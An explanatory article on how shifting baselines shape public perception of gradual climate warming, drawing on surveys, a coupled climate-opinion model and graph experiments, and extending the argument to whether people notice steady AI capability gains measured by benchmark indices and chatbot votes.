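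The sociologists Aaron McCright, Riley Dunlap and Chenyang Xiao found the same kind of bias for the warm winter of 2012. According to a University of Florida summary, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say the winter had been warmer than usual where they lived, and people who thought scientists agreed about climate change were also more likely to say so.

Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, the tendency to reject new information that contradicts what one already believes. It makes survey answers about the weather a poor measure of what people noticed, because the answers may partly reflect their politics. But politics can't explain all the answers. In Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*, based on a March 2026 poll, 65% of people in the West said the winter had been warmer than past ones, and 65% in the East said it had been colder. Both regions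 lean Democratic in national elections, so party could hardly have produced opposite answers.

Gallup also asked people why their winter had been unusual. Of those who reported a warm winter, 68% blamed human-caused climate change and 26% blamed normal variation from year to year. Of those who reported a cold one, 45% blamed climate change and 53% blamed normal variation. So people count warm winters as evidence of climate change more readily than they count cold winters as evidence against it, at least on average across the political parties.

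### Does local warmth change minds?

If people do treat the weather as evidence, the baseline they compare it with should affect what they believe. Moore and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a simple regression of each US county's level of belief in climate change on local temperature anomalies, calculated once from a fixed baseline and once from the learning rule's shifting baseline.

Belief in climate change was related to the shifting-baseline anomalies, even after the researchers controlled for total warming since the 1980s and for differences between states. For example, two counties in the same state might both have warmed by 1°C since the 1980s, one mostly in the last two years and the other by fifteen years ago. If people judge by recent weather, belief should be higher in the first county.

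This is weak evidence, and the researchers presented it as an initial look. The regression compares counties at one time, and counties within a state differ in many other ways that affect belief. A university town and the farming county next to it may have different politics and slightly different recent weather. Neighboring counties also share their weather, so the data contain far fewer independent cases than counties. Moore and colleagues concluded that recent weather plays some role in belief, and said that its connection with remarkability and support for policy needed more work.

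Many other researchers have studied whether temperature affects belief, with mixed results. Of the 73 papers that Howe and colleagues reviewed, 51 compared opinions with measured weather. Several found that people were more worried about climate change, or more certain that it was happening, when the previous days or weeks had been unusually warm. But this effect was small and did not outlast the warm spell, and other studies of short periods found no effect.

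The results for longer periods also conflict. The largest recent US study in the review used 348,500 survey answers from 1999 to 2017 and found slightly more worry where a state's average annual temperature was higher. Three studies found that Americans were more likely to believe in human-caused warming where summers had warmed over ten years. Others found that long-term temperatures had little or no effect.

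Those ten-year results are consistent with a short memory. Since the perceived anomaly follows the rate of warming, a short memory would produce a link between a place's rate and its residents' beliefs. A link between those beliefs and the total amount of warming, once the rate is taken into account, would be harder to reconcile with a short memory.

The most useful studies track opinion over time, because they can show whether it changes with the weather. The review found only a few, which generally showed little or no effect. Monthly temperature anomalies did not predict changes in American opinion over two and a half years from 2008 to 2011. Their effects were minimal in a large panel of US voters from 2010 to 2014.

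Studies that asked people about their own experiences gave much more consistent results than studies that used weather records. Of 32 papers that asked about experience, 27 found that people who said they had experienced unusual weather or the effects of warming also had stronger opinions about climate change. As the studies of 2010 and 2012 showed, people who already worry about climate change are more likely to say they have experienced it, so the link would appear even if the weather changed nobody's mind.

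Gallup's polls hint that worry about global warming rises after winters that people notice were unusually warm. In 2012, 2016 and 2017, between 63% and 79% of Americans said the winter had been unusually warm, and in each of those years the share who worried "a great deal" about global warming was at least five points higher than the year before. But climate policy was also in the news in 2016 and 2017, during Donald Trump's first campaign and first months in office, and the rise in worry that followed came from Democrats and independents.

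Even weather that people notice may not change their beliefs about climate change. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* found that Americans who experienced more record hot days in 2022 rated that year's heat as worse but were not significantly more likely to believe in climate change.

### American opinion while the country warmed

In the latest survey, taken in April 2026 after another decade of warming, 68% of 1,068 American adults thought that global warming was happening and 16% thought that it wasn't (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026, *Climate Change in the American Mind*). In the previous survey in the series, from fall 2025, 72% thought that it was happening, according to NCSE's *Climate Change in the American Mind*. A four-point difference is about what chance can produce between two samples of this size.

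In the same survey, 31% said they discussed global warming with family and friends "occasionally" or "often", while 69% said they did so rarely or never. If 68% think that warming is happening, at least 37% of Americans must believe in it but rarely or never discuss it. These answers are about global warming, not last week's temperature, but they show that people may still believe in something they don't talk about.

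People may also believe in warming without having felt it. While 68% of Americans said that warming was happening, only 46% said that they had personally experienced its effects, so at least 22% must have learned of it in some other way.

In recent years, talk about global warming has also fallen more than belief that humans are the main cause. In 2026, 39% of Americans said they came across global warming in the media at least once a month, down from a record 57% a few years earlier. The share who hear people they know talk about it at least once a month fell from 25% to 17%. Yet 59% still thought warming was mostly human-caused, compared with 62% in the survey Grist reported in early 2019.

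Other pollsters get different levels but a similar pattern. In a March 2026 survey of 3,524 adults by the Pew Research Center, 48% said human activity caused global warming and 12% saw no evidence of warming. Both figures have been stable for about a decade, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). In Gallup's poll, 44% worried a great deal about global warming, close to the record of 46% in 2020. The figure was usually in the low to mid 30s between 2009 and 2016.

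These series don't look like a response to the weather. In the Yale survey, the share of people who thought humans were causing global warming rose by 15 points in the five years after 2013, and local temperatures did not change enough in that time to explain the rise. The share has hardly moved since, although the warming seems to have sped up from around 2015.

Democrats and Republicans have also moved apart on climate change while living through the same warming. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans told Gallup that human pollution was the main cause of warming. By 2026, the figures were 90% and 28%. The average share of Democrats who worried a great deal rose from 49% in 2009–2016 to 69% since 2017, while the Republican average fell from 15% to 11%, with a low of 6% in 2026. Republicans and Democrats live in somewhat different places, but the temperature record can't explain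 why one party became more worried and the other less. Messages from politicians, friends and news outlets plausibly could.

People's short memory for weather may still have slowed acceptance of climate change. If Americans had kept comparing each year with the 1980s, more Republicans might accept the warming by now. Surveys can't measure what people would have believed with a different memory, but we can use a model to work out what would follow from stated assumptions.

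### A model with the short memory inside

Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, built such a model. Most climate projections take future emissions as given. In this one, emissions depend on policy, policy depends on public opinion, and opinion can depend on the weather that the emissions have changed. Each simulated year runs roughly like this:

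1. Emissions set the global temperature, and a random amount of natural variation turns it into that year's weather.
2. People compare the weather with what they consider normal. In some runs this is a fixed baseline, the climate of 1900. In others it is a weighted average of the last eight years, with the weights from the 2019 study.
3. They treat the difference as evidence for or against climate change, which can move them between three groups who support, oppose or have no strong view on climate policy. People also drift toward the opinion that is common among those they know.
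4. With enough supporters, governments raise the price of emitting carbon. The stronger a political system's bias toward the status quo, the larger the majority it takes.
5. A higher price cuts emissions in rich countries, and the rest of the world follows after a delay.

The researchers also added a habit they call biased assimilation. Supporters of climate policy give warm anomalies extra weight and discount cool ones, and opponents do the reverse. *Extreme weather experience and climate change opinion* (Howe, 2021) describes a similar effect, in which extreme weather may reinforce the views of people who already worry while the unconcerned misperceive it or blame something else. Eos' *Unseasonable Weather Entrenches Climate Opinions* reported Bohr's finding that the parties disagreed most in unusually warm or cold months, which fits the same pattern.

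With a fixed baseline, everybody in the model ends up supporting climate policy, however biased they are. The world has become so much warmer than in 1900 that opponents have no cool years left to point to. Everybody comes to support the policy even when the weather has only a very small effect on opinion, because new evidence arrives every year and keeps getting stronger.

When people's baseline for normal weather shifts, natural variation still makes some years seem cool. If people's bias is strong, opponents focus on those years, and giving the weather more influence on opinion then leaves more opponents in 2050 than if people had ignored the weather.

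The invented climate from earlier, which warms by 0.06°C a year with a scatter of 0.3°C, shows how this can happen. Over ten typical years, someone with a short memory experiences warm surprises that add up to about 2.6°C and cool ones that add up to about 0.5°C. An unbiased person sees about five times as much evidence for warming as against it. An opponent who counts cool surprises in full but warm ones at a tenth of their size is left with 0.26°C for warming and about 0.5°C against, so ten years of warming make them more sure that it isn't happening. One who counts warm surprises at more than about a fifth of their size will slowly come to accept that the climate is warming.

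A fixed baseline removes this possibility. After 20 years of the same warming, a typical year is 1.2°C above the original average and almost none are below it. Even someone who counts only a tenth of how far each warm year is above average would have almost no cold years to offset the warm ones.

Moore and colleagues chose the settings for these comparisons to show where the model's behavior changes abruptly, and warned that they are not necessarily the most likely. To find more realistic settings, they ran the opinion and policy parts of the model 20,000 times from 2013 onward and favored the runs that best matched Pew surveys and carbon prices up to 2020 from nine rich countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan.

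In the best-fitting runs, people mostly mixed with others who shared their opinion, changed their minds slowly, and were influenced relatively little by the weather they perceived. This agrees with the weak, short-lived effects in the survey research. It also limits how much a short memory can matter, since people who barely use the weather to form their opinions will reach similar opinions whatever baseline they compare it with.

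The exercise can't show that people have a shifting baseline. Opinion changed slowly between 2013 and 2020, and the model can reproduce that if people rarely meet anyone who disagrees, if persuasion is slow, or if a shifting baseline hides the warming. Eight years of data don't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also gave shifting baselines a higher starting probability because of the 2019 study, so the result doesn't independently confirm that study. They also used a Pew question about whether climate change is a major threat, a minor threat or not a threat as a stand-in for support for policy.

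### What happens in 100,000 runs

They then ran the full model 100,000 times from 2020 to 2100. They drew each setting from the range that best fitted the data if they had any, and otherwise mostly evenly from a plausible range. They sorted the results into five groups, each with similar policies and emissions.

| Group | Share of runs | What happens | Warming by 2091–2100, above 1880–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|
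| Modal path | 48.4% | Emissions peak in the early 2030s and reach zero by 2080 | 2.3°C |
| Aggressive action | 28.2% | Support spreads fast and emissions reach zero by 2060 | 1.8°C |
| Technical challenges | 18.0% | Policy as on the modal path, but clean technology works less well | 3.0°C |
| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | Policy strengthens gradually after 2040 | 3.1°C |
| Little and late | 1.8% | Hardly any policy until after 2080 | 3.6°C |

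Climate policy comes decades late in the last two groups, which together make up just over 5% of runs. Both groups tend to have shifting baselines, but also slow persuasion and political systems that resist change. The "little and late" runs also have strong biased assimilation and people who rarely mix with those who hold different opinions.

A short memory for weather therefore seldom delays policy by itself in this model. The researchers set up the model so that shifting baselines were more likely than fixed ones, so many of the other 95% of runs probably had them too. Policy still came in time in those runs to keep warming to about 3°C or less. Runs with disappointing technology were five times as common as runs with delayed recognition and had almost as much warming.

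These shares are not forecasts. Where the researchers had no data, they mostly treated every value in a range as equally likely, and a different range would give different shares. Each run also keeps its settings for 80 years, so a population that is slow to change its mind in 2020 is still slow in 2090. Moore called both comparisons of the model with real data limited, because there are no long records of opinion, policy and behavior from countries around the world.

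The model simplifies politics most. In the model, policy follows opinion, sometimes slowly, but no party can win an election on other issues and then reverse that policy. Gallup describes something close to that in the United States, where the Trump administration has taken steps to reverse earlier climate policies while public worry stays near its record. Grossmann's *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change* summarizes research by Sam Rowan of Concordia University, who found that neither temperature shocks nor natural disasters seem to lead to climate policy reforms at any level of government.

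## What makes a gradual change noticeable again?

People who judge the weather by the last few years need evidence from outside their own memory to notice a longer change. Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, could have provided it. For much of the 20th century, the lake froze solid and people skated on it. Princeton's winters have warmed by about 4°F (2°C) since 1970, and the ice is now rarely thick enough to hold a skater. Grace Liu, then a student at Princeton University, reconstructed the lake's history from newspaper archives and interviews with longtime residents. She told Grist that people had noticed they got onto the ice less often but "didn't necessarily connect this trend to climate change".

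Liu and three colleagues then tested whether people take a warming trend more seriously when it is presented as a record of whether a lake froze.

### One trend, two graphs

In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues told participants about a fictional town with cold winters and a holiday tradition of skating on the lake. Each person then saw a graph of the winters from 1939 to 2019, which showed either the average temperature of each winter or only whether the lake had frozen. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how much climate change had affected the town. They also rated how much its temperature and lake had changed over the past 50 years.

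People who saw the lake graph gave an average rating of 7.5, compared with 6.6 for people who saw the temperature graph, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. Liu and colleagues estimated the effect from 799 participants at 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings followed bell curves, a random viewer of the lake graph would give a higher rating than a random viewer of the temperature graph about 61% of the time, rather than the 50% expected with no effect. The difference is clear, but many people who saw only temperatures also gave high ratings.

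According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, from Springer Nature Communities, the researchers generated the fictional town's temperature and lake ice data so that both had the same correlation with the passing years. The lake graph kept its advantage even when they drew a trend line through the temperatures, so the group shown temperatures hadn't simply overlooked the warming.

Equal correlations don't quite mean equal warming, though. Imagine 80 winters that warm by 3°C in total, with a scatter of 1.5°C around the trend, and a lake that freezes whenever a winter is colder than the 80-year average. The temperatures have a correlation of 0.50 with the year, but the record of ice-free winters has a correlation of only about 0.42, because it leaves out how cold each winter was. Raising that to 0.50 would take about 3.75°C of warming. If the researchers' matching worked like this, the lake graph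 represented about a quarter more warming than the temperature graph. Its viewers, who had seen no temperatures, rated the rise in temperature as greater, and they would have been partly right.

A repeat with real data avoided this problem because both graphs came from the same places and years. Participants saw either the temperatures or the freezing record of five lakes in the Northern Hemisphere. The average ratings were 7.8 for ice and 6.7 for temperature, a slightly larger gap than for the fictional town. But all five lakes were at risk of losing their ice, and a record of whether a lake froze changes most in such places.

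### Does the lake graph correct people or mislead them?

Liu and colleagues suspected that people see a sudden break in yes-or-no data even when the change is gradual. In the invented town above, the lake would freeze in about 15 of the first 20 winters, 12 of the next 20, 8 of the 20 after that and 5 of the last 20. This decline has no turning point, but someone looking at a row of marks, one for each winter, may well pick out a year when the lake seems to stop freezing.

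In a follow-up experiment with about 400 people, the researchers asked whether the pattern had shifted noticeably and, if so, in which year. Of those who saw the lake graph, 73% reported a shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, and the lake viewers agreed more closely on the year. In both groups, people who saw a shift rated the impact of climate change higher.

This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who already think the impact is large may be more likely to report a break. The researchers mention emotional connection and reduced mental effort as other possible reasons. The lake graph differs from the temperature graph in subject as well as format, and people can picture a winter without skating more easily than a rise of a few degrees. Dubey argues in *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home* that a lake's switch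 from freezing to not freezing feels different from a slope because something that used to happen no longer does.

Rachit Dubey, one of Liu's co-authors, told Grist that "we are not hoodwinking people" because both graphs show the same trend. That is a fair defense of the data, but accurate data can still leave people with a false belief. Viewers who think the town's winters changed abruptly are wrong, and the lake graph made this mistake more common, though more than half of the temperature graph's viewers also saw a break.

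The experiment can't show whether 7.5 or 6.6 is the more accurate rating of the size of the change, because a fictional town has no correct rating. If people normally underrate gradual warming, the lake graph may make their judgments more accurate by giving them a mistaken idea about timing. To find out, researchers would need questions with known answers, such as how many of the next ten winters will bring ice.

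What such a graph shows also depends on its threshold. Freezing is a physical threshold, and a town without ice has lost its skating. In other cases, such as a count of days above 90°F, the person who makes the graph picks the threshold and can exaggerate or hide a trend through that choice. A much colder town could warm by the same 3°C while its lake still froze every winter, and its yes-or-no graph would show no change. The graph also stops changing once a lake no longer freezes, however much warmer the winters become. Jennifer Marlon, who studies climate communication at Yale, told Grist that such graphics could convey urgency but tend to lose complexity and richness.

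Dubey also thinks the result explains the popularity of the "climate stripes", a graphic by the climate scientist Ed Hawkins that gives each year a color from blue to red. But the study did not include the stripes, and they use many shades, so they aren't yes-or-no data.

### Records nobody can feel

A record hot day is also a yes-or-no event, but nobody can tell just by being outside whether a day has set a record. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* (Hyde and Albarracín, 2023) defines a record hot day as one hotter than any earlier day on record for the same place and calendar date. At Philadelphia's airport, the record for June 1 was 96°F, so 97°F on that date would break it. Three days at 100°F there would break no records in the first week of July but three in the last week. Two counties can therefore have equally hot summers but very different numbers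 of records, depending on when past heat waves occurred.

Hyde and Albarracín used this accident to separate the effect of records from the effect of heat. In a December 2022 survey, American adults used a five-point scale to compare excessive daytime heat across the country that year with previous years. The researchers matched the answers of 1,605 people in 625 counties with the number of record hot days in each person's county. The average was 7.2 such days, and 16% of people lived in counties with none.

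Each record day moved people's answers 0.008 points toward "much worse", after adjustment for local weather, political party, news habits and characteristics such as age and education. For the average person, that adds up to 0.06 points over the year. About 16 record days would match the gap between a Democrat's answer and an independent's.

The estimate is small and somewhat fragile. With only weather controls it was 0.014, so almost two-fifths of it disappeared once the researchers accounted for who lived where. Unmeasured differences between counties might account for some of the rest. When the researchers used the logarithm of the number of records, the effect fell just short of the usual standard for significance.

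The estimated effect of an average year's records on belief in climate change was a rise of about one percentage point, which was not significant. The margin of error ran from a fall of about one point to a rise of more than three, so a small effect is still possible. Hyde and Albarracín suggest that belief in climate change is part of some people's political identity, while anyone can say that a summer was hot without conceding anything.

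The effect on perceived heat is odd because 97°F is the same temperature whether the old record was 96°F or 98°F. Hyde and Albarracín conclude that people must learn of records through weather reports and conversation. They add that weather presenters typically compare today's weather with historical data only when discussing records. If so, a report of a broken record lets residents compare today's weather with decades that their own sense of normal no longer includes.

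But the researchers didn't measure what people had heard about records. The effect was strongest for records in January, February, April and September, and people can notice an unusually warm January day without the news. The main controls included the county's average warmth for the year and the number of days above 90°F, neither of which would capture a single unusually warm winter day. Some of the effect may therefore come from people feeling the weather themselves.

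Another reason for caution is that results can depend on how extreme weather is measured. In the University at Buffalo's *How to Prove Anything with the Weather* (2026), the social scientists Franziska Quoß and Lukas Rudolph followed almost 3,000 Swiss residents through the record-breaking summers of 2018 and 2019. They tested whether exposure to extreme weather changed support for climate policy, using 34 published definitions of extreme weather. Exposure appeared to raise support under two definitions and lower it under one, and the other 31 showed no significant effect. People with more exposure also didn't perceive the weather as more extreme. The American result covers only one way of counting records in one year, so it needs to be replicated.

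### What news reports add to a record

If people learn about records from the news, they may not hear about climate change at the same time. In June 2025, a heat dome, a stalled mass of hot air, broke more than 280 temperature records in the United States. Media Matters, an advocacy group that monitors the media, counted 159 segments about it on national television, of which six mentioned climate change (*National TV news largely failed to connect the record-breaking eastern U.S. heat*). Vowell (2026), in *Three in four UK newspaper articles on record-breaking heatwave didn’t mention climate*, reports a British campaigning think tank's finding that 72% of national newspaper articles about the heat in the last full week of June 2026 did not mention climate change. The share that did ranged from 6% in the Sun to 64% in the Financial Times.

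Coverage like this could explain why Americans who lived through more records thought the heat was worse without changing their minds about the climate. They would have heard that a record had fallen but not why records keep falling. However, audiences can infer the cause themselves. Vowell also cites a YouGov poll in which 71% of Britons thought climate change had probably caused the heatwave.

In *Climate news mediates extreme weather effects on climate change concern*, Peisker, Hoffmann and Muttarak (2026) combined surveys from 200 European regions between 2014 and 2019 with articles from 2,481 online news outlets. Unusual warmth, compared with 1981 to 2010, led to more climate coverage and to more people naming climate change as one of the two most important issues facing the European Union. Coverage in national outlets raised concern, but coverage in regional outlets had no significant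 effect.

National coverage accounted for only about 12 to 15% of the link between warmth and concern. The rest could have come from people's own experience, conversation or television, none of which the researchers measured. Even the 12 to 15% is uncertain, because they calculated that a weak hidden influence on both news and concern could reduce it to zero.

### A fixed comparison and something to count

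The lake and the heat record both keep old years in the comparison, as a fixed baseline does, and both produce events that people can count. The graph experiment varied only whether people saw countable events. Both graphs began in 1939, so both groups could see the old climate, and the lake group's higher ratings came from the way its graph presented it. A long record therefore helps people less than it could if they see it only as a sloping scatter of points. A broken heat record supplies both the comparison and the event, so we can't tell from the survey which of them mattered.

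The two also behave differently as warming continues, because each new record sets a higher temperature for the next one to beat. In a stable climate, the 50th year has a 2% chance of being the warmest so far, and the 100th year a 1% chance. In the invented climate used earlier, which warms by 0.06°C a year with a scatter of 0.3°C, a little over one year in four would be the warmest so far, for as long as the warming kept its pace.

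Someone with a short memory would still hear of a new weather record every few years. But the frequency of records depends on how fast the climate is warming, not on how much it has warmed, and people could get used to hearing about them. A count based on a fixed threshold, such as the number of winters with ice in each decade, keeps changing with the total warming until the ice is gone.

### How long do the effects last?

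Liu and colleagues questioned people right after showing them a graph, and left the effect on people's actions to future work. There seems to be no published test of whether a yes-or-no graph still affects anyone weeks later. The December survey on heat records is weak evidence of a longer effect, since records from January and February still seemed to matter, but Hyde and Albarracín warn that these monthly estimates are noisy.

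*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by one to four percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. A graph that makes a fictional town look more affected by climate change may do no better at changing what people support or pay for.

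Repetition may help such effects last. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (2026) tested climate advertisements on social media, surveying people 6, 80, 154 and 229 days after the campaign's launch. At all four dates, one set of advertisements made people about twice as likely to hold accurate beliefs about the speed of climate change, and another increased support for investment in green energy. A third had no significant effect, probably because of a badly worded question. Because the days were counted from the launch, these results don't show how long the effect of a single viewing lasts.

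*Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022) reports a four-wave experiment in which the effects of reading climate science news wore off with time and with exposure to skeptical opinion pieces. People are also getting fewer reminders, as worldwide climate coverage fell by 14% in 2025 and was 38% below its 2021 peak, according to MeCCO, a University of Colorado project that tracks climate news.

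Extreme weather has a similarly brief influence. In *Come Rain or Shine*, Sansone (2026) compared the same British people's answers in different years, sometimes within 30 days of extreme heat and sometimes not. Extreme heat raised an index of climate concern by about 3% of its average, and the effect faded within two to three months. In Australia, researchers who tracked beliefs, votes and solar panel installations from 2013 to 2022 found a shift only in a short period after a disaster, according to UNSW Sydney (2026).

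Sansone also found that repeated heat seemed to hold back concern about the climate. British people became more concerned between the surveys of 2012–2014 and 2018–2020, but concern rose about two points less, on a 100-point scale, among those who had been through the most hot spells than among similar people who had been through none. Sansone accepts that political changes in those years, which included the Brexit referendum, could have affected some areas more than others. People who have got used to hot spells might well react this way. But the gap was largest among homeowners and people who had been the most worried at the start, so Sansone thinks that people with more at stake may instead have played down the danger to calm their anxiety.

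## Would the same window hide steady gains in AI capability?

The argument about weather seems to apply to AI too, because models improve from year to year much as a warming climate gets hotter. If people base their idea of what a computer can ordinarily do on the last few years, they compare each new model with other recent ones, and it always seems better by about the same amount. After ten years, AI might do things that would have astonished them at the start, although no single release had seemed alarming. A government that waited for public alarm before acting might still be waiting after all those gains.

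Some features of AI make this argument stronger. Companies release models so often that people tend to compare each one with a model only slightly weaker. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* gave this as a reason that progress "has felt slowed". Standards for humanlike intelligence also keep moving as AI passes one test after another, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

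The learning rule can test the argument, but it needs a series of numbers for AI capability, like the temperature record for weather.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes such a series, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests of abilities such as mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because it can't separate the best models once they all get nearly everything right. To combine the benchmarks, Epoch AI fits a curve to each one that predicts a model's score from its overall ability. Models have taken overlapping sets of tests, so Epoch AI can estimate both how hard each test is and how capable each model is.

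The index's units are arbitrary because Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. A rise from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as one from 100 to 110. When the index began, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" calculated by METR, an organization that tests AI. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The index shares the weaknesses of its benchmarks, and a developer can inflate a model's score by tuning the model for particular tests.

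In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen steadily, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. These models work through a problem step by step before answering.

GPT-5 scored only 2.5 points higher than the best model of two months earlier, but about 24 points higher than GPT-4 from March 2023. When Epoch AI compared the numbered versions directly, GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's. Someone who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have seen a much larger improvement than someone who tried each model as it came out.

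### What the learning rule gives

If AI capability rises steadily, the gap people perceive between current AI and what feels normal is the yearly rise times the mean lag. With the invented weights used for warming, the mean lag is 3.47 years, so if AI improved by 14 points a year, people would always find it about 49 points better than normal (14 × 3.47). If they compared it only with the average of the past twelve months, the mean lag would be half a year and the gap 7 points.

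This is only an illustration, because the weights imitate how Americans responded to cool and cold weeks, and nobody has estimated how much weight people give to the AI of two or five years ago. The index also doesn't cover eight past years. It starts with models from January 2023. Epoch AI once extended it back to December 2021 but warned that the earlier scores were very uncertain.

The real scores allow a rough check. On September 1, 2026, the best score in Epoch AI's data was 162.5, up from 130.0 two years earlier and 126.2 three years earlier. If no older model was better than GPT-4, the weather weights give a gap of at least 35 points. For the past twelve months, the gap was about 5.5 points, a little under 7 because no model had set a record since June.

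The gap is 35 points rather than 49 partly because progress was slower before September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by only about 6 points a year. A person with the weather weights would still be comparing today's AI with those slower years, so the gap should keep widening until the early 2030s, even if the pace stays at 14 points a year.

The analogy therefore partly holds. Once progress has been steady for longer than the window, a moving baseline keeps AI from becoming more surprising, however far it has come. But the remaining gap between AI and the baseline is substantial, at about twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Even a 7-point gap would mean a time horizon about 2.6 times as long, if the early relationship still held.

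A gap of fixed size can still be hard to see if the variation around it is large enough, as it is for temperature. In the invented climate, a year's warming of 0.06°C is a fifth of the 0.3°C scatter. The record-setting models on the index were all within about 2.2 points of the straight line, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and a year of AI progress is about 12 times that.

| What people compare with | Mean lag | Gap for warming | Gap divided by scatter | Gap for AI | Gap divided by scatter |
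|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two to eight years ago (invented weights) | 3.47 years | 0.21°C | 0.7 | 49 points | about 40 |
| The past twelve months | 6 months | 0.03°C | 0.1 | 7 points | about 6 |
| The past three months | 6 weeks | under 0.01°C | under 0.1 | 1.8 points | about 1.5 |

Year-to-year variation would hide AI progress as well as it hides warming in this example only if the mean lag were about three weeks. But progress could be hard to notice even with a somewhat longer memory. Someone who compared AI with the past three months would see a gap of 1.8 points, which is smaller than both the average step from one record to the next (2.2 points) and the uncertainty in a leading model's score (about 3 points either way). So someone who uses the best models might miss progress at this pace with a window of a few months, but not with a window of a few years.

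### No cool years, but plenty of bad answers

The scatter in this calculation comes from the best models' scores on dozens of tests. The best score can't fall, since a weak new model leaves the old record in place. The index therefore has no equivalent of the cool years that people who doubt the warming can point to. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took the lead one after another between February 2024 and June 2026, some by less than the uncertainty in their scores. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, whereas GPT-4 had led for 352 days before them.

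However, people experience AI through the particular tasks they ask for help with, not through an average of 50 benchmarks, and even a very good model may give a bad answer. *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI* (2026) describes what researchers call the "jagged frontier": models do some tasks well and fail at others that seem similar, and which tasks they fail at changes with each release. For example, Epoch AI's July 2026 newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the best model scored 56% on a test that asks AI to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. It also reported that models showed little evidence of learning from experience when they played a complex board game over and over, whereas most human players would learn.

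A bad answer can work like a cool year, because it gives people a reason to think that nothing has improved. Suppose the quality of help that one person gets varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 18 points, a number invented for this example. If that person compares each answer with the past twelve months, about 35% will seem worse than normal, compared with 50% if AI weren't improving. If they use the weather weights instead, fewer than one in 200 will seem worse. Uneven performance can therefore hide a lot of progress from people with a short memory, but hardly any from people with a memory of several years.

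### How fast does the standard for AI move?

The answer depends heavily on how quickly people get used to better AI. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a question, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models. The model versions never changed, so any change in the votes on the same pair could not be due to the models.

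For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs appeared often in both years, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. To check whether people had started asking harder questions, the researchers looked at easy questions in English, where the share still rose by 1.30 points a month. It also rose when they compared each voter only with that voter's earlier votes. People who arrived later were harsher from their first vote, probably because using AI elsewhere had already raised their standards.

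The models on the site improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to beat an average one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet the share of votes in which visitors rejected both answers rose slightly, from 19.4% at the start to 20.6% at the end. If visitors had been judging against the AI of two to eight years earlier, that share should have fallen a lot. Their standard seems to have caught up with the models within months, much faster than people's sense of normal weather adjusts.

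So the seven-point gap is closer to the truth for these visitors than the 49-point one, but the study has limits. The average quality of the models rose at an almost constant rate, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu could not separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over the same months. Visitors may have become better at spotting mistakes, for example. People who choose to compare chatbots probably also update their expectations faster than other people. And a vote for "both are bad" shows dissatisfaction rather than a lack of surprise, since a person can be amazed that a machine writes a poem at all and still think the poem is bad.

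The votes also showed that progress remained easy to see in direct comparisons. When visitors in 2024 preferred one answer, they chose the stronger model's about two-thirds of the time, and this share did not change over the year. Unlike a January from 1985, an old model can be compared side by side with a new one, as long as the old one is still available. What people are used to may affect their impressions of each model, but it hardly affects their choice between two answers on the same screen.

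### Releases and firsts

The climate warms gradually, while AI progress comes in releases with names and dates. People can count these, as they could count the winters when the lake froze in the graph experiment. The most striking events are those in which AI does something no machine had done before. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 became the first AI system to score higher than human experts on a very hard set of PhD-level science questions, according to Lovely's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (2025). Little more than a year earlier, the best model had barely done better than guessing. There had been no comparable result before, so a person who heard about it could find it remarkable however short or long a period they compared it with.

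Like heat records, though, each first can happen only once, and people may get used to hearing about firsts. A first may also change fewer beliefs than one would expect. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* found that people who lived through more record hot days thought the heat had been worse that year, but not that flooding, hurricanes or wildfires had. By analogy, a result like o1's might convince people that AI is good at science questions without changing what they expect from it at work, though nobody has tested this.

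People can also count some of AI's consequences without trying a model or reading benchmark scores. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can find such flaws by itself. Someone who runs a company's computers would notice that many urgent updates.

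### Most people see products

Benchmark scores can rise a lot without much change in how well AI does the tasks most people use it for. Lovely argued that the gains came in specialist work such as graduate-level science, while everyday users still ran into obvious errors. This can happen because, on the curves behind the index, a model's success rate on a task rises quickly when the task is about as hard as the model can manage, and slowly when it is much easier or much harder.

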